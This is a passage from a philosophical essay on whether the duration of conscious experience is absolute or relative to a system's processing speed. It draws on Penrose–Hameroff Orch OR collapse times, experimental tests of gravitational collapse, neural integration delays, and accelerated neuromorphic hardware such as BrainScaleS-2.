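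### Character, felt duration and value

Simone's runs could be the same in three ways. Each experience could have the same character as its counterpart, each stretch of experience could feel as long as its counterpart, and the lives could be equally good or bad. None of these follows from another without a further premise.

Lee imagines one person watching a two-hour film while another, whose experience runs at a different pace, watches it at double speed. Each moment of the fast viewing might feel exactly like the corresponding moment of the slow one. Lee concludes that the rate of experience is not part of what the experience is like. Anyone who agrees can accept that the two viewings match in character without deciding whether they feel equally long.

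The blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) relies on the principle that two experiences are equally good or bad in themselves if having one is exactly like having the other. It applies this to a five-minute pain and a ten-minute pain during which time seems to pass twice as fast, and concludes that they are equally bad. But it assumes that having one of these pains is exactly like having the other, so a supporter of the felt-duration version could accept the principle and deny that it applies to Simone's runs.

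The post also considers an opposing argument that ten minutes of pain seems to contain more pain than five, because we could describe it as 600 one-second pains instead of 300. It responds that more pain is worse only if everything else is equal, and here the pace of experience differs.

The thesis tests intuitions about value with three imaginary arcade games, each lasting a few minutes. In the first, your brain runs so fast that you live through decades. The second is an ordinary game with the same average level of happiness. The third gives you false memories of having lived for decades. The first seems to matter far more than the others, even to someone who knows that all three take only minutes. The author can't say why, since no moment of the first game contains more happiness than a moment of the second, but keeps the intuition anyway.

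Someone could agree that the decades in the first game feel like decades and still measure their value in clock time. Michael offered a different reason for separating felt duration from value. Suppose two people lead nearly identical lives over the same number of years, but one has experiences at twice the rate. Both want to marry, have children and reduce suffering in the world. If what matters is whether people get what they want, the faster person's life is not worth twice as much. Mogensen thinks a longer pain might be worse fundamentally because of something other than its clock duration or felt duration.

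## Physical theories and accelerated hardware

The arguments about Simone's faster and slower lives rest largely on what people find believable. A law of nature would be stronger evidence. If a law fixed how many seconds an experience takes, regardless of what else happened in the brain, speeding up every neuron would not shorten the experience, and the relative-time view would be false.

A theory with such a law would have to contain a duration that physics fixes independently of how the system is organized. A neuron's membrane time constant also depends on physics, but it isn't absolute in this sense because it shrinks along with everything else when the whole neuron runs faster. The clearest candidate is orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), a theory of consciousness that the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have developed since the early 1990s.

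### A collapse time set by gravity

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more locations. Nobody ever sees a chair in two places, and physicists disagree about why. Penrose thinks gravity is responsible. A mass in one place curves space and time slightly differently from the same mass in another place, and he argues that a combination of the two curvatures is unstable. After a while it collapses into one or the other. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) give the average time this takes as:

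t ≈ ħ/E

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass, which is roughly the energy needed to pull an object away from a copy of itself against their gravitational attraction. More mass means a larger E and a faster collapse. An isolated electron could stay in superposition for thousands of years, while a cat would collapse in less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds.

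Hameroff and Penrose locate the superpositions that matter for consciousness in microtubules, which are tubes inside neurons made of a protein called tubulin. If a superposition is suitably organized and stays isolated from its surroundings until it collapses, the collapse brings a moment of conscious experience. They suggest that these moments might come 40 times a second, to match a brain rhythm often linked to consciousness. Each collapse would then take 25 ms, which gives:

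E ≈ ħ/t = (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J s)/(0.025 s) ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻³³ J

That is about a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E measures an uncertainty in energy, so it doesn't have to be comparable to the energies of ordinary chemistry.

Because gravity is so weak, even this tiny energy requires a lot of matter. A carbon nucleus displaced by about its own width contributes roughly 10⁻⁴⁷ J, so the brain would need about 4 × 10¹⁴ of them. A tubulin molecule has about the mass of 9,000 carbon atoms, so the brain would need around 40 billion tubulin molecules. Hameroff and Penrose, who call their numbers extremely rough, get 20 billion. If a thousandth of the tubulin in each neuron took part, those 20 billion molecules would be spread across about 20,000 neurons.

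### What the formula fixes

The formula contains ħ, a constant of nature, but Hameroff and Penrose chose the duration of 25 ms to match the brain rhythm and then calculated how much tubulin it would take. A moment of 500 ms would need only about a billion molecules. Because a large enough superposition could make the moment much shorter, the formula doesn't set the minimum duration that the existence version of the absolute-time view requires.

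But the formula ties duration to mass, which makes uniform scaling harder. Suppose all the signals in a brain travelled twice as fast but the same tubulin molecules went into superposition. E would be unchanged, so each collapse would still take 25 ms, during which twice as many signalling steps would occur. For the collapses to speed up by the same factor, E would have to double. But in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, Hameroff takes the intensity of an experience to be proportional to E. The faster brain's experiences would then be twice as intense, which the relative-time view doesn't allow.

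Hameroff also suggests that when conscious moments come faster, time seems to pass more slowly, as in a car accident. This is close to Merino-Rajme's idea of counting frames. It conflicts with the felt-duration version of the absolute-time view, on which a second of experience should feel equally long however many moments it contains.

Hameroff and Penrose point out that the 25 ms is only an average, like the half-life of a radioactive atom, so collapses would come at irregular intervals and could hardly produce a steady rhythm. In 2014 they proposed that collapse might take only about a ten-millionth of a second, with the slower rhythm arising as a beat between two fast oscillations. Piano tuners hear such beats when two strings are slightly out of tune. If one oscillation runs at 10.000000 megahertz (million cycles a second) and another at 10.000040, the strength of their combined signal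 rises and falls 40 times a second.

The revision makes the theory easier to defend, because superpositions need to survive only briefly, but gravity no longer explains the 25 ms. The beat frequency is the difference between two frequencies, so if both doubled, it would double too. Conscious moments would then get shorter in a faster brain, as would the cycles of any other brain rhythm.

### Objections and tests

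The best-known objection is that the brain is too warm and crowded for superpositions to last. Contact with the environment destroys them, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999) calculated in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* that this takes between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. Even the longest estimate is 250 billion times shorter than 25 ms.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, revised the assumptions and got 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, still at least 250 times too short. They reached 10 to 100 ms only by supposing that a gel around the microtubules also orders the nearby water, protecting the superposition. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a recent review by Ma and Wang (2026), cites an experiment in which a quantum state in microtubules lasted about 10⁻⁸ seconds. This is roughly what the beat version needs but 2.5 million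 times too short for the original version.

Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2013) complain in *The Revised Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness* that the theory doesn't identify what is in superposition. They had tested an earlier version, in which tubulin switched between two shapes, and found that the switch required an irreversible chemical reaction, so it couldn't work as the theory needed. Hameroff and Penrose then suggested other candidates, including the fleeting electric dipoles that make molecules attract one another. Reimers and colleagues object that these are fluctuations, not distinct states that could store information. The objection is strong, because calculating how long a superposition will last requires knowing what is in superposition.

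Supporters cite experiments on anaesthesia. Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference II*, describe an experiment from Wiest's laboratory in which eight rats took 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas after receiving a drug that binds to microtubules. Ma and Wang report broadly similar results in mice. These findings suggest that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but they could do so without any quantum effects, and the experiments don't test the collapse time. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, a 2025 paper by supporters, concedes that nobody has yet proved the brain-wide entanglement of microtubules on which the theory relies.

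Wiest and Puniani also argue that sudden collapse would explain why perception seems to update in discrete steps. But Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues found integration windows ranging from 290 to 450 ms in different observers. If each window ended in a collapse, E would have to be about 1.5 times as large in the observers with the shortest windows as in those with the longest, and the theory gives no independent reason to expect this.

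Physicists have tested some of the underlying physics. Lajos Diósi arrived at the same collapse time as Penrose but added a mechanism in which random noise constantly jostles all matter, which would make charged particles give off faint radiation. In *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) review the searches for this radiation, including their own from 2021. For that search, they ran a germanium detector for about 62 days in an underground laboratory in Italy and counted 576 events, against 506 expected from ordinary radioactivity. They found no compelling sign of the predicted radiation.

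The amount of radiation the theory predicts depends on how far it smears out each particle's mass. Without any smearing, E would be infinite. The 2021 result requires a smearing distance of at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times the value that follows from Penrose's proposal to use the natural spread in a nucleus's position. In 2026 XENONnT, a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon, raised the minimum to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

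These experiments rule out Diósi's mechanism combined with Penrose's smearing distance. They do not test t ≈ ħ/E by itself, because Penrose has never specified a mechanism that would produce radiation. They do make it harder to combine Orch OR with Diósi's mechanism. Hameroff and Penrose treat a carbon nucleus as a ball with a radius of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, about 180,000 times smaller than the new minimum smearing distance. More smearing would make E much smaller, so the same 20 billion tubulin molecules would take far longer than 25 ms to collapse.

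A direct test would put a small object into a superposition of two places and time its collapse. Hameroff and Penrose suggest a crystal ten micrometres across, which would have to stay in superposition for seconds or minutes. Curceanu and colleagues think shielding such an experiment from heat and other disturbances still requires better techniques.

### Delays that nobody posits as constants

Some experiments seem to show that a conscious sensation needs a minimum amount of neural activity. Benjamin Libet electrically stimulated the touch area of the cortex in patients who were awake during brain surgery. They felt something in the hand only if the stimulation lasted long enough. Wiest and Puniani put the minimum at 100 to 200 ms, while Hameroff gives up to 500 ms.

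Libet's result is better evidence for a minimum duration than an order threshold is, because he varied how long the brain was active and not just the gap between two stimuli. Still, the activity may have needed that long to build up and spread. Libet did not change the pace of the patients' neurons, so the result doesn't show whether the minimum would be the same in a faster brain.

Global workspace theory and recurrent processing theory explain such delays by the time that signals take to travel and interact. On the workspace theory, the broadcast has to spread until the parts of the network keep one another active. On recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed, it is enough for later sensory areas to send signals back to earlier ones. Both processes take time, up to a few hundred milliseconds after the stimulus. If a signal has to pass between areas n times,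 and each pass involves a travel time c and a response time s, the delay is:

D = n(c + s)

In an invented example, eight passes, each with 10 ms of travel and 15 ms of response, produce a delay of 200 ms. In a brain running at double speed, each pass would take 5 ms of travel and 7.5 ms of response, and the delay would be 100 ms. Neither theory includes a law that would make 100 ms too short. A supporter of either could add one, but would need a separate reason for it.

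Integrated information theory doesn't specify a fixed number of milliseconds either. The relevant timescale is the one at which a system's causal structure is most integrated, and it would be shorter in a faster copy. If experience requires particular biological chemistry, as the philosopher John Searle's view suggests it might, the speed of the necessary reactions could limit how fast a conscious system can run, but that limit would come from the material rather than from a law about how long experience takes.

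### Neurons a thousand times faster

Engineers have built electronic neurons that run much faster than biological ones. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, is a neuromorphic chip, meaning its design imitates nervous tissue. Its neurons are analog circuits in which the continuously varying voltage on a capacitor represents the voltage across a neuron's membrane. Digital circuits carry spikes between neurons.

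A capacitor loses its charge with a time constant:

T = C/g

Here C is the capacitance, the charge stored per volt, and g is the conductance of the path through which the charge leaks away. A neuron with a capacitance of 200 picofarads and a conductance of 10 nanosiemens has a time constant of 20 ms. A circuit with 2 picofarads and 100 nanosiemens has a time constant of 20 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second). The circuit is 1,000 times as fast because it stores a hundredth of the charge per volt and has ten times the conductance.

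These values are only illustrative, but *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (2019) gives the same explanation for BrainScaleS-2. Chip technology naturally provides small capacitances and large conductances, which make the time constants of the system's neurons and synapses about 1,000 times shorter than typical biological values. The first BrainScaleS system was faster, emulating up to 10,000 seconds of a biological network's activity in one second, according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019).

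The factor of 1,000 is a design figure that real chips match only approximately. Their analog components differ slightly from one another, so engineers have to calibrate them towards the biological values they want. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) lists this calibration among the system's distinguishing features. If calibration left one time constant 10% too long, an integration window that depended on it would also be 10% too long relative to the others, much as unequal cooling changes relative timing in a brain. The digital parts of the chip run at their own speeds. The model neurons also leave out most of a real neuron's chemistry, so even perfect calibration would scale only a set of equations, not a whole brain.

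Nothing suggests that BrainScaleS-2 has perceptual windows like ours. The table simply applies its factor to durations proposed or measured in people.

| Duration | In a person | At 1,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pöppel's proposed unit for perceiving order | 30 ms | 30 µs |
| One alpha cycle at 10 Hz | 100 ms | 100 µs |
| Longest measured window for merging visual features | 450 ms | 450 µs |
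| Pöppel's proposed present | 3 s | 3 ms |

Someone who believed that experience needs at least a millisecond of activity would have to decide which row of the table that minimum applies to, because the 450 µs window is too short but the 3 ms present is long enough. The 25 ms collapse of Orch OR doesn't belong in the table, because it would shrink to 25 µs only if E rose to 4.2 × 10⁻³⁰ J. If E stayed the same, a single collapse would still take 25 ms, about eight times as long as the faster mind's present.

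### Simulated time and processor time

*Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) contrasts analog circuits, whose voltages actually behave like those of neurons, with conventional simulation, in which a computer calculates what the voltages would be. A simple program might update each voltage V with the rule:

new V = V − (Δt/T)V

If the time step Δt is 0.1 ms and the time constant T is 20 ms, the voltage falls by 0.5% at each step. The 0.1 ms is a number in the program, and the processor might take a microsecond or an hour to carry out the step.

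An integration window of 450 ms takes 4,500 of these steps. The processor computes them in 4.5 ms at a microsecond per step, or in 4.5 seconds at a millisecond per step, but the simulated window lasts 450 ms in both cases. The engineers could also pause the run between steps, because the computer keeps the numbers in memory. Leaving an analog chip alone would not pause it, because the charge on its capacitors would keep leaking.

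For a digital simulation, the absolute-time view has to be about processor time, because simulated time is only a label. Its supporters must also decide whether the waits between steps count, as with the pauses in Simone's simulated life. The analog chip largely avoids this complication because its voltages change continuously. It is therefore physically closer to uniform scaling than a digital simulation on a faster processor.

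### A fast mind in a slow world

If a mind ran 1,000 times faster than ours and the world did not, a 200 ms syllable would be like 200 seconds to that mind. The 272 ms windows that Norman-Haignere and colleagues found in parts of the human auditory cortex would last 272 µs and cover about a 700th of the syllable. Musical notes would be just as hard to recognise. The air pressure in a 440 Hz note completes a cycle every 2.3 ms, which would be like 2.3 seconds to the faster mind. It might detect a slow rise and fall in pressure, but probably not a pitch.

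Movement would also be a problem, because arms don't speed up with the brain. Reaching for a cup takes about half a second, which would be more than eight minutes at the faster mind's pace. Any part of the brain that relied on quick feedback from the hand would have to wait for it.

Engineers face a version of this problem. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) notes that the first BrainScaleS circuits can't produce time constants long enough to interact with the world in real time. One solution is to speed up the environment too. *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture* (Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2020) presents three examples in which both an artificial agent and its environment run several orders of magnitude faster than their biological models.

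Another solution is to store the input. A device could record a second of speech and play it to the faster mind in a millisecond, so that every sound was the right length for its windows. The mind would then wait 999 ms for the next recording, which is nearly 17 minutes at its own pace, so conversation would be tedious but possible. A mind 1,000 times slower than ours would be worse off, because storing the input wouldn't help it reply soon enough for a conversation.

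The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, argued that speed is essential to intelligence because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to do anything about it is not intelligent in practice, however complex its brain. He imagines two machines running the same program, one made of beer cans and string and a million times slower. Only the fast one could guide a body through the world, and Dennett thinks we might reasonably call it a mind but not the slow one.

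Dennett denies that passing some critical speed has a mysterious effect of its own, so his view is not an absolute-time one, though it might sound like it. Slowing down the outside world would help the slow machine as much as speeding up the machine would. If everything that mattered to a creature happened a hundred times more slowly, the creature could think a hundred times more slowly without loss. Dennett is concerned with the system's speed relative to its surroundings, whereas the relative-time view concerns the relative speeds of processes inside the system.

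Dennett also speculated that only organic brains might be fast enough for intelligent behaviour in real time. He cited an estimate by Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. Supercomputers have since passed 10¹⁸. Dennett acknowledged that the brain's true figure might be far higher, if molecules inside each neuron do much of the computing. But the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him that a neuron could not use the speed of its molecules, because their effects spread too slowly.

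Dennett was replying to Searle, who holds that the ability to control a body is irrelevant to whether a system has a mind. On this view, a robot could cope perfectly well in the world and experience nothing. Dennett finds this incoherent, because experience would then make no difference that anyone else could detect. If Searle is right, a system that runs too slowly to catch a ball lacks that ability but might still have experiences.

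Experimenters can measure competences such as following speech, catching a ball and answering in time. Both the absolute-time and relative-time views predict that these will suffer if only the mind changes speed. Experience would also change on either view, because a mind that detects slow changes in air pressure isn't hearing a note. To isolate the effect of clock time, an experimenter would have to speed up the surroundings too, as Schreiber and colleagues did with their artificial agents. The faster mind would then be as competent as before on either view.
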